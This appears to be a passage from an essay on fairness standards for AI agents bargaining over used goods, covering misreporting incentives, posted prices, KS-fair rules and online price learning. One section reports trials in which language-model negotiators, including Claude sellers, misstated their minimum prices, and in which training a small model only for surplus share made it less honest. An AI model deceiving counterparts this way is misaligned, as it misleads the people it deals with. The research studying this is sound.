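The seller of a used bike knows its faults, so if she admits that she would take $40, the buyer may wonder what is wrong with it. Even an honest seller of a sound bike therefore has a reason to name a high figure. Ausubel and colleagues describe a case in which the seller's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the buyer's is always a fixed multiple of it. If the multiple is below 2, no procedure that both sides would willingly join produces any trade, even though the buyer always values the item more.

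### Changing the fairness rule

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Lying in negotiations* that all bargaining solutions are equally easy to exploit by lying, so switching to another fairness rule would not help. If one side is honest and the other knows its preferences, the liar can obtain any outcome that the rule would choose for some possible counterpart by claiming to be that counterpart. Agreeing on a rule therefore only fixes the list of outcomes from which the liar will choose.

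In the bike example, a seller who knows the buyer's $100 limit and wants $99 would report $98 as her minimum under an equal split. If the standard gave her only a quarter of the surplus, she would report $98.67 and still get $99. Under the floor rule, which ignores a dealer's offer until it exceeds $50, she would invent a dealer's offer of $99.

Armstrong adds that this freedom does not always help the liar. If a coin toss decides which side dictates the terms, neither side gains by lying about its preferences, but such rules lose much of the gain from trade. The argument also assumes that the liar knows the other side's preferences, which matters a great deal for the bike. The seller gets nearly $100 if she knows the limit, $80 if she only expects an honest report of it, and $63.33 if both sides shade without knowing the other's value. An agent that opens by disclosing its principal's limit,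 hoping for an equally frank answer, gives the seller the information she needs to get nearly $100. Sealed reports to a third party avoid this, though both sides still have an incentive to shade.

Economists have studied the same problem through "distortion games", in which each side reports a whole payoff function and a bargaining rule picks the outcome from the reports. Payoff functions include attitudes to risk, and the Nash rule gives less to a risk-averse party. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) summarises the simplest results. If everyone knows what the parties want and only their attitudes to risk are private, each side's best report under the Nash rule is the least risk-averse one available, whatever the other side reports. When a single good is at stake, the result is an equal division.

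Here lying makes the division more equal. The risk-averse seller, who would get $60 under the Nash rule with honest reports, claims to be indifferent to risk and gets $70. But this result assumes that nobody can claim to enjoy risk. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, drops that assumption, arguing that people who misreport their preferences have no reason to stop at claiming indifference. In Gómez's version, a coin toss decides who takes everything if the reports are too extreme for the Nash rule to handle. Any division that both sides prefer to that coin toss can then be an equilibrium, so there is a range of possible outcomes instead of one. For the risk-averse seller of the bike, the range is $55 to $70. Whoever can commit to a report first chooses the price within that range.

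When preferences over the goods themselves are private, the choice of rule matters even less. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) considers two parties dividing several goods under a class of rules that includes those of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky. Under every rule in the class, strategic reporting can lead to any division that a competitive market would produce if both sides started with equal incomes. Kıbrıs extends the analysis to parties who start with goods of their own, and to every rule that wastes nothing and leaves nobody worse off than before. If both sides report linear payoff functions, the equilibria are exactly the market outcomes, subject to the limits on what is available, so choosing Kalai-Smorodinsky over Nash for its fairness would not change the set of results.

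In large markets that is a respectable outcome. With one buyer, one seller and one bike, it barely narrows the price, because every price from $40 to $100 clears the market. Misreporting under an equal split can also produce any of these prices. If both sides report $85, for example, the price is $85 and neither gains by changing their report. The seller would get less by reporting a lower figure and lose the sale by reporting a higher one, while the buyer would pay more by reporting a higher figure and lose the bike by reporting a lower one. The rule therefore no longer singles out $70, the price it would set if both reported truthfully. These models assume that each side responds to what the other will actually report, which strangers on a sales platform can only guess.

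### How people answer

People in experiments shade their offers much as the theory predicts, and they continue even when it no longer benefits them. In *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, Parco and Murphy (2012) had 40 students make sealed offers over fifty rounds with changing partners. Sellers had values up to 100 and buyers up to 200. The experimenters added a bonus to each deal, so that a buyer earned their own value minus the seller's offer, and a seller earned the buyer's offer minus their own value. Each person's offer therefore affected their own earnings only by determining whether there was a deal, so honesty was the best strategy whatever the other side did. The instructions explained how earnings were calculated.

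Even so, 40.5% of the sellers' offers exceeded their true value by more than five units, compared with 81.2% without a bonus. Only 22.2% were exactly truthful, up from 2.5%. Buyers similarly shaded 44.9% of their bids by more than five units, but some of that shading did not reduce their own earnings. A buyer with a value of 180 could bid 110 and still be sure of a deal, while reducing the seller's earnings. The pairs closed about 89% of the worthwhile deals, whereas honest offers would have closed all of them. Offers moved closer to the truth over the fifty rounds, so some of the shading was probably a habit carried over from ordinary bargaining. A seller on a classifieds site has the same habit but lacks the repeated practice needed to lose it. A standard that relies on honest answers therefore has to make honesty profitable and convince people that it is.

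Conversation can reduce this distortion. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) let people talk before submitting sealed offers. Pairs who talked captured more of the available gain than any equilibrium allows, especially if they talked face to face. They did this by agreeing on a single price that reflected both values, which both then submitted. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, in *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*, compared face-to-face talk, written messages and silence in the same kind of game. These results don't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because it describes what self-interested parties can achieve and some people are more honest than self-interest requires.

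People are selective about whom they are honest with, though. In *Trust and Truth* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2009), pairs of strangers first played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or take advantage of the other. The same pairs then bargained over an item whose value to each player was private. Communication made bargaining much more efficient when both players had cooperated, but had no significant effect when one had not. Cooperative players lied more about their values to partners who had not cooperated. An AI agent contacting a private seller for the first time has no such history with them and can usually communicate only by text, so the results for face-to-face talk are an optimistic guide to what it can expect.

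The seller's answer still puts an upper limit on her reservation value, because she has no reason to report less than her true minimum unless she is confused or generous. If she says $60, the agent can fairly conclude that her reservation value is at most $60 and that the equal-split price is at most $80. It cannot tell from her answer alone how far below $60 her true minimum is.

### How language models answer

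When both parties are AI agents, the relevant habits come from training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues based their May 2026 grocery trials on a version of the Chatterjee-Samuelson game that ran for up to six rounds. In each round, buyer and seller both submitted an offer and a written message. Unlike in the original game, the buyer's value was always higher than the seller's, and the models closed at least 97.5% of their deals. Misleading statements could therefore change the division but rarely prevented a sale.

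GPT-5.2, one of the five models, also rated how honestly the agents described their own limits. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, 2 meant withholding information, 3 meant openness while still pursuing one's own interest, and 4 meant helping the other side even at one's own expense. When only one side knew both values, that side's average score was between 1.01 and 1.26 for every model. In one trial, a Claude seller with a minimum of $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. In another, a Claude seller claimed a minimum about $1 above its real one. The uninformed agents were mildly trusting, averaging 2.25 to 2.69 on a similar scale for credulity.

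The exact scores depend on the judge. For three of the models, GPT-5.2 classed 4% to 7% of the informed agents' conduct as outright lying, while a second judge, GLM 5.2, classed 10% to 25% that way. One of the researchers rated 20 trials by hand and was stricter than any of the model judges. But the judges agreed closely on which groups of agents were more honest, and GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2 both ranked Claude Opus 4.7 lowest of the five.

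Even so, misleading the other side did not secure a better deal, since the uninformed agents still took the larger share of the surplus. They conceded more than they did when both sides had full information, but their opening offers were so extreme that they finished ahead. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this to Thomas Schelling's observation that weakness in bargaining can be a strength, since ignorance worked like a commitment to a tough position. When they reran the game without messages for GPT-5.2, the uninformed buyer lost about half of its advantage and the uninformed seller kept almost all of its own, so the offers contributed more to the advantage than the messages did.

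Requiring honesty would not have made the division fair in these trials. The agent buying the bike could open low because it sincerely believed the seller would take $20, say nothing false, and still end up with well over half the surplus. A smaller model did not show this effect, so ignorance is not a reliable advantage.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rewarding it only for its share of the surplus and giving it nothing for a failed deal. Training the buyer moved prices in its favour by about 45% of the surplus and lowered its honesty score by about 0.35. Training the seller moved prices in its favour by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method, and lowered its honesty score by 0.44 or 0.72. With the second method, the average price was above the buyer's own limit. In the bike example, the buyer would pay $101.50 for something worth $100. That seller's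 deal rate also fell by 28 percentage points.

The reward did not include deception. The effect on prices had the same direction for goods costing up to $10,000, and honesty fell at every price level. When a single model learned to play both roles against itself, prices favoured the seller rather than splitting the surplus evenly, and failed deals lost up to 14% of the total surplus. The experiment covers one small model, but it gives a platform good reason to ask what an agent's training rewarded before relying on what the agent says about its limit.

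### What a negotiator may say about its limit

Professional ethics rules tolerate much of this distortion. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. But Comment 2 to the rule says that, by convention, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement "ordinarily are not taken as statements of material fact". A lawyer whose client would settle for $40,000 can therefore usually say, without breaking the rule, that the client won't take less than $60,000. The reasoning is that experienced negotiators discount such statements and so aren't misled by them.

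The exemption is narrow. In Formal Opinion 06-439 (2006), the association's ethics committee distinguished posturing about what a client will accept from false statements of fact, such as a company lawyer telling a union that a benefit would cost $100 per employee when the true figure was $20. American courts draw a similar line in fraud cases, and a false claim about a rival offer can count as fraud. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court of Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had invented a higher offer from someone else.

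In the bike sale, the comment excuses statements like the seller's "I won't go below $60," but "A dealer has offered me $60" is a false factual claim that can be checked. Law and custom protect the agent much better from the second lie than from the first. This difference matters for a fairness standard because both lies raise the price by the same $10 under the walk-away rule.

Rule 4.1 binds lawyers, not private sellers or software agents, so a standard for AI agents can be stricter, and there is a good case for making it so. The comment to the rule relies on a convention among experienced negotiators, which someone selling a single bike may not share. A standard that measures surplus shares also depends on the figures that the comment allows people to misstate.

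The agent should not have to disclose its limit, because that would expose the buyer to the exploitation Armstrong describes. A workable rule would let the agent withhold information but not mislead, which puts the line between 2 and 1 on the scale that Miceli-Barone and colleagues used. The agent may offer $55 and decline to say how much higher it could go, but it may not claim that $55 is all the buyer has.

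## Rules that make an honest answer pay, and what they cost

The seller gains by overstating her minimum because the agent uses her answer to set the price. Setting the price before anyone asks her removes that incentive. Suppose the classifieds site sells every bike of this model at $50 and asks both sides only whether they accept. The seller, who could get $40 from the dealer, gains $10 by accepting. If her minimum were $55, accepting would cost her $5. She does best by answering honestly whatever the buyer does, and the same is true of the buyer's agent. Economists call a trading rule truthful if no party gains by misreporting its value, and the posted price is the simplest such rule.

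The posted price also doesn't depend on anything the two sides know. At $50, a seller who needs $60 keeps her bike even though the buyer would have paid $100. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, only half of the worthwhile deals happen at $50. Those deals still capture 75% of the available gains, because most of the missed deals would have produced small gains.

### Why the price cannot adapt

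Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, showed that posted prices are essentially the only rules under which each trader has a best answer that does not depend on what the other does. A rule that adjusts the price to the pair therefore generally cannot make honesty the best policy regardless of what the other trader does. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) gives a short proof for rules without chance or subsidy, which is easy to follow with numbers.

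Suppose a rule makes a sale when the seller needs $40 and the buyer's limit is $50, and also when the seller needs $60 and the limit is $100. It must then make a sale when the seller needs $40 and the limit is $100, since both sides are at least as keen to trade. In that sale the buyer cannot pay more than $50, because he could have claimed a limit of $50 and still bought the bike. The seller cannot receive less than $60, because she could have claimed to need $60 and still sold it. A subsidy would have to cover the gap of at least $10. Without one, the amount a seller needs in one sale can never exceed the buyer's limit in another. Some single price is therefore high enough for every seller who trades and low enough for every buyer who trades, and posting that price would produce all of those sales.

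Adding a helmet and a lock to the negotiation does not help. *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices* (Hagen and Hernando-Veciana, 2021) proves the same result for a buyer and seller bargaining over quantities of several goods.

How much a posted price loses depends on how well it fits the market. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites McAfee's result that a price based on the medians keeps at least half of all gains from trade when the median buyer values the item more than the median seller. Where worthwhile deals are rare, a posted price can lose nearly all the gains, although *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) reports that the share a posted price guarantees falls only logarithmically as such deals become rarer.

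### An equal split that takes time

The proof above does not rule out rules that use chance or delay. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2023), in *Bargaining Under Incomplete Information with the Help of Delay*, keep the midpoint price and postpone the sale to give both sides a reason to report their values honestly. The smaller the surplus they report, the longer they wait. With values between $0 and $100, a reported surplus of $60 means waiting until the gains are worth 60% of what they would be today. If each day of delay reduces both sides' gains by 5%, the wait is about ten days.

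| Seller's report | Price if the limit is $100 | Share of the gain left after the wait | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $60 | 80% | $16 |
| $40 (true) | $70 | 60% | $18 |
| $60 | $80 | 40% | $16 |
| $80 | $90 | 20% | $10 |

A higher report still raises the price, but now it also makes her wait longer, and the two effects balance exactly when she reports truthfully, whatever limit the buyer reports. A lottery has the same effect as the wait if it gives the seller a 60% chance of getting $70 and otherwise lets her keep the bike. A posted price drawn at random between $0 and $100 also works, because it has a 60% chance of falling between $40 and $100 and averages $70 when it does.

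If both values are equally likely to be anywhere in the range, the waiting destroys half the gains from trade. The rule also works only if both sides are committed to the wait. Once the reports have revealed a $60 surplus, buyer and seller would both rather trade today, and if they expected to, they would shade their reports as before.

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk show that two people can in theory keep to the schedule without an enforcer, by taking turns to make offers. The seller who needs $40 stays silent until day ten and then asks for $70, which a buyer with a limit of $100 accepts. A buyer with a limit of $80 would refuse, wait until about day 18 and offer $60. If either trader departs from the schedule, the other assumes that trader is as eager to deal as anyone could be, and the one who departed gets nothing. Strangers on a sales site seem unlikely to behave like this.

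### A coin toss for the right to make the offer

Under the random-offer rule, one side, chosen by coin toss, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The other side has no reason to lie, since it faces a fixed price. The side making the offer proposes whatever price serves it best, given its beliefs about the other side.

If the seller wins the toss and thinks the buyer's limit could be anywhere up to $100, she chooses the price p that maximises (p − 40)(100 − p), which is $70. If the agent wins and thinks her minimum could be anywhere up to $100, it maximises (100 − p)p and offers $50. The bike sells either way, at $60 on average. If the buyer's limit were $65, the agent would refuse the seller's price of $70, and a deal with a surplus of $25 would be lost.

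The next table compares the rules when each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. The last row shows the sealed-offer game in which both sides shade their offers.

| Rule | Seller's gain on the bike | Buyer's gain on the bike | Gains kept over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price of $50 | $10 | $50 | 75% |
| Random offer (average) | $20 | $40 | 75% |
| Midpoint price with delay | $18 | $18 | 50% |
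| Sealed offers with shading | $23.33 | $36.67 | 84% |

Of the four rules, only delay divides this surplus equally, but it gives the seller less than the coin toss does and the buyer less than half of what the coin toss does. If we judged the rules only by how equally they divide the surplus, delay would rank first.

The coin toss can do worse under other distributions of values. It always keeps at least half of the gains that the best possible rule could keep, but that rule may itself lose up to half of all gains. Liu and colleagues report a guarantee of about 37% of all gains and examples in which the coin toss keeps no more than 43.7%. *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) points out that this can happen with just one buyer and one seller. These examples are built to be as bad as possible, and few markets will resemble them.

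*Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (2018) describes the price cap, a compromise between the coin toss and the posted price. One side proposes a price within a fixed limit, and the other accepts or refuses. With a cap of $70, a seller who needs only $20 and knows nothing about the buyer would ask for $60, and so would also sell to buyers whose limits lie between $60 and $70, who would refuse a posted price of $70. For every posted price, some price cap produces more efficient trade.

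### Why equal average gains can be a bad requirement

None of the rules that keep most of the gains from trade splits each surplus equally. A weaker standard would require only that buyers and sellers gain the same amount ex ante, but Babaioff, Feng and Manaker Morag (2025) show in *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms* that even this can eliminate almost all trade.

In their example, the seller places no value on the item, as when selling copies of a program. The buyer's value lies between $1 and a maximum, here $1,000, and the chance that it is at least p dollars is 1/p. Economists call this an equal-revenue distribution, because every price in the range earns the seller $1 on average. The item always sells at $1 but sells only one time in a hundred at $100.

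At a price of $1, the seller gains $1 and the buyer gains an average of $6.91 (the natural logarithm of 1,000). To equalize these average gains, the price must rise to about $368, at which only one buyer in 368 buys. The seller, whom the rule was meant to help, still earns $1 on average, while the total gain falls from $7.91 to $2 and more than 99% of the sales disappear. No truthful rule avoids this, because the seller cannot average more than $1 under any of them. As the maximum value rises, the fraction of the gains that survives approaches zero.

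In a related example, a rule that equalizes the two sides' average gains leaves both with a tiny fraction of what a coin toss would give them. Buyer and seller would both vote against the rule before learning their values, so it is hard to defend as fair to either.

### The same fraction of the best possible gain

Babaioff and colleagues propose a different requirement, based on the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Each side has an ideal, which is the highest average gain it could get under any truthful rule that both sides join willingly and that needs no subsidy. A side reaches its ideal when it makes the take-it-or-leave-it offer. A rule is KS-fair if the average gains of the two sides are the same fraction of their ideals:

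seller's average gain / seller's ideal = buyer's average gain / buyer's ideal

In the equal-revenue example, the seller's ideal is $1 and the buyer's is $7.91, which he would get if the item were free. A price of about $0.89 gives each side 89% of its ideal. Every buyer is willing to pay that price, so no gain from trade is lost.

Their main illustration has a buyer whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and, again, a seller with no use for the item. At a price of 0.2, the sale happens 80% of the time:

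- **Seller:** she earns 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on average. Her ideal comes from a price of 0.5, which sells half the time and earns 0.25. She gets 0.16 / 0.25 = 64% of it.
- **Buyer:** those who buy have an average value of 0.6, so their average gain is 0.4, and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The buyer's ideal is a price of zero, worth 0.5 on average. He gets 0.32 / 0.5 = 64% of it.

Together they gain 0.48 of a possible 0.5, or 96%. Their average gains would be equal at a price of one third, but together they would then get 89% of the possible gains.

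The bike sale is the mirror image, because the agent knows the buyer's $100 limit but not the seller's value. If her value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the KS-fair price is $80. Four in five sellers accept it and gain $40 on average, so the average gain per attempt is $32, compared with an ideal of $50. The buyer gains $20 in four out of five attempts, an average of $16, compared with the $25 he would average by offering $50. Both again get 64% of their ideal. The seller in our example receives $40 of the $60 surplus.

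This result may surprise the agent's principal, who pays $10 more than under an equal split. In both versions, the side with the private value gets twice as much on average as the side whose value is known. The private side has the higher ideal because no truthful rule can take away all of its gain. One can object that this rewards a party for having a private value, much as the walk-away rule rewards a party for having a good fallback. In its defence, any rule that gave this side much less would have to prevent more sales.

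The next table gives the share of the best truthful rule's gains that KS-fair rules can guarantee.

| Setting | Rule that achieves it | Guaranteed share | Ceiling for every KS-fair rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any values on either side | Weighted coin toss | 50% | 50% |
| Zero-value seller, regular buyer | Posted price | 85.1% | 87.7% |
| Zero-value seller, monotone-hazard-rate buyer | Posted price | 91.3% | 94.4% |

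The 50% guarantee comes from tossing a coin to decide who makes the offer. With a fair coin, each side averages at least half its ideal, because it gets its ideal whenever it makes the offer. If one side still gets a lower fraction of its ideal, weighting the coin in its favour can make the fractions equal without pushing either below a half. The two ideals add up to at least as much as the best truthful rule produces, so the two sides together get at least half of that amount. No higher guarantee is possible, because for one artificial set of buyer values no KS-fair rule does better than 50%. For those values, a KS-fair posted price achieves almost nothing, so the coin is necessary.

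The guarantees are much higher, and a single posted price is enough to achieve them, when the distribution of the buyer's values is regular or has a monotone hazard rate. A distribution is regular if, as the seller lowers the price to reach more buyers, each additional sale adds no more revenue than the one before. It has a monotone hazard rate if, as the price rises, the remaining buyers drop out at a rate that never falls. The second condition is stricter, and the uniform and exponential distributions meet both. The seller's value is set to zero for convenience, but any value that everyone knows would work.

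These results are averages, and KS-fairness cannot hold separately for each value a buyer might have. If every buyer had to gain the same fraction of his own ideal, honest reporting would require giving each of them the same chance of getting the item for nothing. The seller would then earn nothing, so the common fraction would have to be zero. Babaioff and colleagues draw the same conclusion for fairness ex post, but that conclusion is too strong. If the seller values the item at zero and the buyer values it at v dollars, the midpoint rule with delay leaves each side v²/200 dollars. The two sides have equal ideals, so they gain equal fractions of them, and the sale takes place.

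A standard can also leave the choice of rule to the stronger party. The guarantees in the table still hold if a monopolist may pick any truthful rule that is KS-fair, but a monopolist whose choice is unrestricted can destroy nearly all of the gains. *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* (2026) extends KS-fairness to one seller and several buyers, which is closer to what happens when someone advertises a bike.

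### Learning a fair price from yes and no

A KS-fair price depends on how values are distributed, which a new platform doesn't know. It can learn from its own sales, but after each attempt at a posted price, it knows only whether the seller accepted and whether the buyer did.

*Fair Online Bilateral Trade* (Bachoc, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) studies a platform that posts one price to each new buyer and seller and scores each sale by the smaller of their two gains. For our bike, a price of $70 scores 30 and a price of $60 scores 20. The usual score is the total gain, which is 60 at either price, so it gives the platform no reason to prefer one.

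The price that maximises one score can also be very different from the price that maximises the other. For example, sellers might need either nothing or $90, with equal probability, while buyers would always pay $100. A price of $90 completes every sale and maximises the total gain, but the smaller of the two sides' gains averages $5. A price of $50 raises that average to $25 but excludes every seller who needs $90, and some people would not consider that fairer.

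If both sides accept $70, the platform still can't tell what the smaller gain is, because the seller might have needed $69 or nothing. Bachoc and colleagues solve this by using the fact that the smaller gain is the largest u for which the seller would still accept a price u dollars lower and the buyer would still accept a price u dollars higher. In our example, at a price of $70, u is 30 for both. The platform doesn't have to ask the same pair both questions. It can combine many answers from different sales, such as the seller's answer at $60 from one and the buyer's answer at $80 from another. Their algorithm tries evenly spaced prices and then settles on the one with the best estimated score.

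They measure the cost of learning by regret, the total amount by which the platform's scores fall short of those from the best single price. The results depend on what the values are like:

- **The same two values in every sale:** regret grows with the logarithm of the number of sales, so going from a thousand sales to a million only doubles it.
- **Varying values, with buyers and sellers independent of each other:** regret grows roughly as the number of sales to the power 2/3. Eight times as many sales bring about four times the regret, so the shortfall per sale halves.
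- **Varying values that may be related:** in the worst case, the shortfall per sale never shrinks.
- **Values revealed after each sale:** regret grows as the square root of the number of sales, even if the values are related.

The third case matters most for used goods, because their condition affects both values. In one market, the seller's and buyer's values are equally likely to be ($0, $62.50), ($37.50, $37.50) or ($62.50, $100). In another, they are equally likely to be ($0, $37.50), ($37.50, $100) or ($62.50, $62.50). The best price is $31.25 in the first market and $68.75 in the second, yet at every price the two markets produce the same pattern of yeses and noes. A platform cannot tell which market it is in, so it loses at least $2 per sale in one of them, however long it runs. Sorting listings by model and condition should reduce the problem, and so should asking people for their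 true values after the sale, when the answer can no longer change their price.

Even in the favourable cases, the platform chooses prices for the first few hundred pairs to learn from them, and some of those prices are lopsided or prevent a sale.

Scoring by the smaller gain alone is a strict choice. Bachoc, Colomboni and Kaufmann (2026), in *Repeated Bilateral Trade*, ask which scores make sense at all. They require that a score can be read as an equal gain for both sides, that it scales with the gains, and that it is zero when one side takes everything. This leaves a single family. With x and y for the two gains, the score is

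((x^λ + y^λ) / 2)^(1/λ),

where λ is negative, together with the limit as λ approaches zero. That limit is √(xy), which ranks prices as the Nash product does. As λ becomes more and more negative, the score approaches the smaller gain, the measure associated with Rawls. Bachoc, Cesari and Colomboni (2026), in *From Fairness to Efficiency in Repeated Bilateral Trade*, continue the family to positive λ. At λ = 1, the score is the average of the two gains, which depends only on efficiency.

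| Price of the bike | Gains (seller, buyer) | Smaller gain | λ = 0 (Nash) | λ = 1/2 | λ = 1 (efficiency) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | $30, $30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| $60 | $20, $40 | 20 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 30 |
| $90 | $50, $10 | 10 | 22.4 | 26.2 | 30 |
| $100 | $60, $0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 30 |

For a known pair of values, every measure except pure efficiency gives a price of $70. The measures differ in how much inequality they allow in one sale to make other sales possible, which matters when one price has to apply to many pairs.

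For every fairness measure in the family from Rawls to Nash, regret again grows as the number of sales to the power 2/3, provided that buyers' and sellers' values are independent. The same answers to trial prices can be used for every measure, so a platform can run one trial period and choose its measure afterwards. This helps a platform that has to consult its users or a regulator before committing to a measure. Halving the error takes about four times as many trial sales.

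Learning becomes harder beyond Nash. The October 2026 paper by Bachoc, Cesari and Colomboni shows that for any positive λ, some distributions are impossible to learn, even when the two sides' values are independent. Much of the total gain can depend on setting a price within one narrow band, which the platform may never find. Missing that band does little harm under the stricter fairness measures, because a sale there gives one side almost nothing and so scores little. The earlier learning rate is possible again if values are spread out, with no single figure too common. That condition may well fail for used bikes, since people tend to think in round numbers and a dealer may pay everyone the same $40.

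### Prices that depend on facts

All of these rules assume that nobody else will ever learn the seller's value, but some private facts come out later. A contract can then set a different price for each possible fact, so neither side has to take the other's word when they sign.

de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2019), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, use the example of a laptop maker and a chip supplier dividing a future profit. The supplier knows whether its new chip will be ready, and the laptop maker knows whether its other components will be new. Each gives the other a 50% chance of having the new version. The profit is $15 million if everything is new, $9 million if an old chip has to work with new components, and $12 million if the components are old. All of this will be plain to both firms when production starts.

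An obvious contract applies the Nash rule to whatever profit results. Because the supplier is risk-averse and the laptop maker isn't, the rule gives the supplier a third of the profit, which is $5 million, $3 million or $4 million. But the supplier then bears risk from the laptop maker's components. With a new chip it would get $4 million or $5 million, and with an old one $3 million or $4 million. Paying it a flat $4.5 million for a new chip and $3.5 million for an old one removes that risk, and the laptop maker's expected profit stays at $8 million.

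Splitting each outcome fairly is therefore usually wasteful when the parties differ in their attitude to risk. Several contracts avoid this waste, including one that pays the supplier $4 million whatever happens. De Clippel and colleagues model the bargaining and find that efficient agreements approach the contract with $4.5 million and $3.5 million as the risk of a breakdown vanishes. That contract comes from a solution proposed by Myerson, and it also pays the supplier more for bringing the better chip.

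For the bike, the most useful fact is the dealer's offer. The agent could propose $50 plus half of any dealer's offer the seller can document, which comes to $70 if she shows her $40 offer. Claiming a $60 offer without documenting it earns her nothing extra. However, anyone who knows the standard can work out the buyer's $100 limit from the formula, and a friendly dealer who writes down $90 would raise the price to $95. The formula also doesn't help a seller who is holding out because she still enjoys riding the bike, since no document will show what that is worth to her.

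A contingent price works better when the item may have a hidden fault. The agent might pay $70 on condition that the seller refunds $20 if a mechanic finds a crack in the hinge within a week. A seller who knows the hinge is sound loses nothing by agreeing, and she can then admit, without making the buyer suspect a fault, that she would take a low price.

### What an agent can do on its own

An agent without a platform can still make one offer and refuse to haggle. The seller then does best by answering honestly, provided she believes that a refusal ends the talks. If she expects a second offer, she may do better by refusing a good first one. Software has an advantage over people here because its operator can forbid a second offer in advance, but the seller needs a reason to believe the operator has done so.

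The offer can be unfair even if the seller is honest. An agent free to choose the price would offer $50, which is best for the buyer and leaves the seller a sixth of the surplus. The standard therefore has to specify how the agent sets the price, for instance by the KS-fair calculation that gave $80. That calculation needs a distribution of sellers' values, which an agent buying its first bike doesn't have. A firm whose agents buy thousands of items is better placed to estimate one, because it knows its own principals' limits and sees how sellers respond. But it also has an interest in interpreting those responses in the buyers' favour.

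The coin toss needs a coin that neither side controls. Two strangers can use the last digit of a lottery number drawn after they have agreed to the rule. It is harder to get a seller to accept that she may have to answer a single final offer, because she could ignore the proposal and wait for another buyer. Weighting the coin to make the toss KS-fair requires the same data as calculating the KS-fair price.

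A contingent price works between two parties if both can see the fact the price depends on before any money changes hands, as with the dealer's written offer. The refund for a cracked hinge is less reliable, because the seller already has the $70 by the time the mechanic has looked at the bike. Unless somebody else holds the $20 for a week, the agent is relying on her to send it back.

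## Estimating the value from offers, words and data

An agent without a platform, a trusted coin toss or a dealer's written offer has to estimate the seller's reservation value. It starts with a belief about the lowest price similar sellers would accept, revises that belief as the seller makes and refuses offers, and calculates a price from the revised belief.

Suppose the agent thinks her value is equally likely to be anything from $20 to $70. The average is $45, so the price is (100 + 45) / 2 = $72.50, which every seller in that range would accept. The buyer gains $27.50 and sellers gain $27.50 on average, so the division is equal ex ante, but it can be very unequal ex post. A seller who needs $20 gains $52.50, which is 66% of the surplus, while one who needs $70 gains $2.50, or 8%. Our seller, who needs $40, gains $32.50 of the $60.

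### The starting belief

Data on reservation values are scarce. A classifieds site records asking prices and sometimes sale prices, but rarely the lowest price a seller would have accepted. Anyone estimating reservation values from these records has to assume how those values relate to asking prices.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues made such an assumption in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) to build test negotiations from 2,332 Craigslist and Amazon products. For a Craigslist item, they took the posted price as the high end of its price history and half of it as the low end. They then drew the seller's value uniformly from 60% to 90% of the low end. So if a bike is listed at $100, the seller's value is between $30 and $45, and the price for our buyer is $68.75.

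The assumption is convenient for a simulation but would be risky in a real purchase, because it rules out every seller who needs more than 45% of her asking price. A seller who still enjoys riding her bike and needs $55 would get $13.75 of a $45 surplus, and nothing she did in the talks could correct the estimate. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief, multiplies the probability of each possible value by the chance that a seller with that value would behave as this one did, so a value that starts with zero probability keeps it. A standard should therefore require a starting belief wide enough to include unusual sellers, even though a wide belief makes the price less accurate for typical ones.

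### Reading her offers

The simplest updates cut off one end of the range. If the seller says she needs at least $60, the range shrinks to $20–$60 and the price falls to $70. If she refuses an offer, the agent can drop all values below that offer.

Her concessions may carry more information. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses simulated sellers who lower their asking price at each step by some fraction of its distance from their reservation value, plus or minus random noise. Suppose our seller does this with a constant fraction and no noise, and asks for $90, then $80, then $72. Her second concession ($8) is a fifth smaller than her first ($10), so the first must have reduced the distance to her reservation value by a fifth. That distance was therefore $50 when she asked for $90, and her reservation value is $40.

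This calculation is very sensitive to small changes in her prices. If her third price is $73 instead of $72, the same steps give a reservation value of about $57, and if it is $71, they give minus $10. People also round their prices. The simulated sellers concede at a rate that depends on how urgent the sale is, how aggressive they are and how much the other side has just conceded, so a slow concession can mean a high reservation value, a stubborn seller or a buyer who has been conceding too quickly.

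### How inference rewards a refusal

Suppose the agent opens at $45 to see how the seller reacts, and she refuses. If the agent concludes that her reservation value is above $45, its belief becomes $45 to $70, with an average of $57.50, and the price rises to $78.75, whereas the true equal split is $70. By refusing an offer that would have given her $5, the seller has raised her gain to $38.75.

Any seller who understands the procedure will do the same, including one who needs only $20. The agent then learns nothing from the refusal, so a correct update leaves its belief at $20 to $70 and the price at $72.50. The error came from the agent's assumption that a seller who needs $40 would never refuse $45, not from Bayes' rule.

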